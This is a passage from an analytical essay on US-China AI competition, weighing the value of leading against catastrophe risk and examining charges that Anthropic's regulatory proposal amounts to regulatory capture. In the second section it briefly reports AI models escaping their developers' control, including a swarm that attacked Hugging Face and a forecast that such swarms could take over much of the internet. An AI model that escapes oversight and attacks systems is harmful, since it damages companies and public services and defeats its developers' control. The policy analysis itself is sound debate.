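The companies' delays may soon provide evidence on the second premise. If Chinese progress slows when American companies withhold models or block distillation, ChinaTalk's argument will look much stronger. The test will be imperfect, because Chinese developers can learn from the four Gemini 4 models Google has released since mid-October. The governments' intentions are easier to test, because either government could propose a limit that both can check and see whether the other accepts.

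### Is losing the lead the worse outcome?

Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, has said that if China took the lead "nothing else would matter". Trump also argues that winning would help the United States deal with AI's risks. This argument has some merit, because a leading country can find and fix flaws in its own systems before a rival has a model that can exploit them.

A model outside its developer's control can harm the country that built it. Amodei fears that within six to 12 months a swarm like the one that attacked Hugging Face could take over much of the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. American companies and public services would be among the victims. This is a forecast by someone who sells AI, and the summer's actual damage was small. But leading in AI does not protect a country from its own uncontrolled systems, and may mean that it faces the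 danger first.

In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) questions how much the lead is worth. He agrees that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues, but thinks the claim that losing the lead would be disastrous has been asserted more than demonstrated. He argues that those who make it don't explain how a few months' advantage in models would become military dominance, which also depends on factories, energy, engineers and allies. He also questions the assumption that the United States would still control AI powerful enough to outweigh all of those.

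The third premise also leaves out probabilities. A rule is worth having if:

reduction in the chance of catastrophe × harm of catastrophe > increase in the chance of losing the lead × harm of losing it

If a rule cut the chance of catastrophe by two percentage points but raised the chance of losing the lead by ten, it would be worthwhile only if a catastrophe were more than five times as bad as losing the lead. If both chances changed by two points, a catastrophe would only have to be slightly worse. The chance of catastrophe must also include the risk from Chinese models, since a strict American law helps less if a careless developer elsewhere takes the lead.

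This premise is the hardest to settle because nobody can measure these quantities well. Researchers could test whether a lead of a few months has helped defenders by counting how many of the flaws that Claude Mythos Preview found in April 2026 were still unfixed when Chinese models became able to find them. On the other side of the inequality, a full record of incidents would show whether loss of control is becoming more frequent or more damaging.

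### The charge of regulatory capture

Regulatory capture occurs when an industry shapes the rules to benefit itself. Malone News gives the example of Chicago's big meatpackers, who supported federal inspection from 1891 because it reopened European markets to them. The 1906 law kept taxpayers paying for the inspectors and extended the requirements to smaller competitors. But Americans also got inspected meat, so a rule that suits large companies can still protect the public.

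Critics suspect Amodei of the same motive. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* argues that his plan would impose costs on newcomers that only rich companies can afford. It also reports that Anthropic is paying Accenture $1 billion over five years to act as an evaluator, which gives Accenture a reason to keep its client happy. OhmyNews finds it suspicious that he renewed his call just as Google's Gemini 4 was overtaking Anthropic's models. The timing is weak evidence, because he asked the Senate for a testing and auditing regime in 2023.

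According to OhmyNews, Sacks says Anthropic is lobbying for a threshold of 10²⁵ operations, although companies now train frontier models with about 10²⁷, a hundred times as many. He thinks a start-up that adapts an open-weight model of that size would "presumably" face every duty in the law, and that "the regulatory capture could not be more obvious".

The duties in Anthropic's published proposal of June 2026 would apply only to developers that exceed 10²⁵ operations and either have more than $500 million in AI revenue or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research, according to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*. Few start-ups would meet either financial condition, so the proposal does not fit Sacks's description. He would have a good case if the text that Anthropic's lobbyists are promoting leaves those conditions out.

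A company's motives matter less than the text of the bill, so legislators can test the charge by listing every company the bill would cover. If it covered only a dozen or so of the largest developers, the rules would do little to shut out small rivals, whatever Anthropic hoped to gain. If it covered hundreds of businesses that only adapt other companies' models, Sacks would be largely right. Legislators should also check who chooses and pays the evaluators, because a fair threshold would not help much if the largest companies could hire friendly ones.
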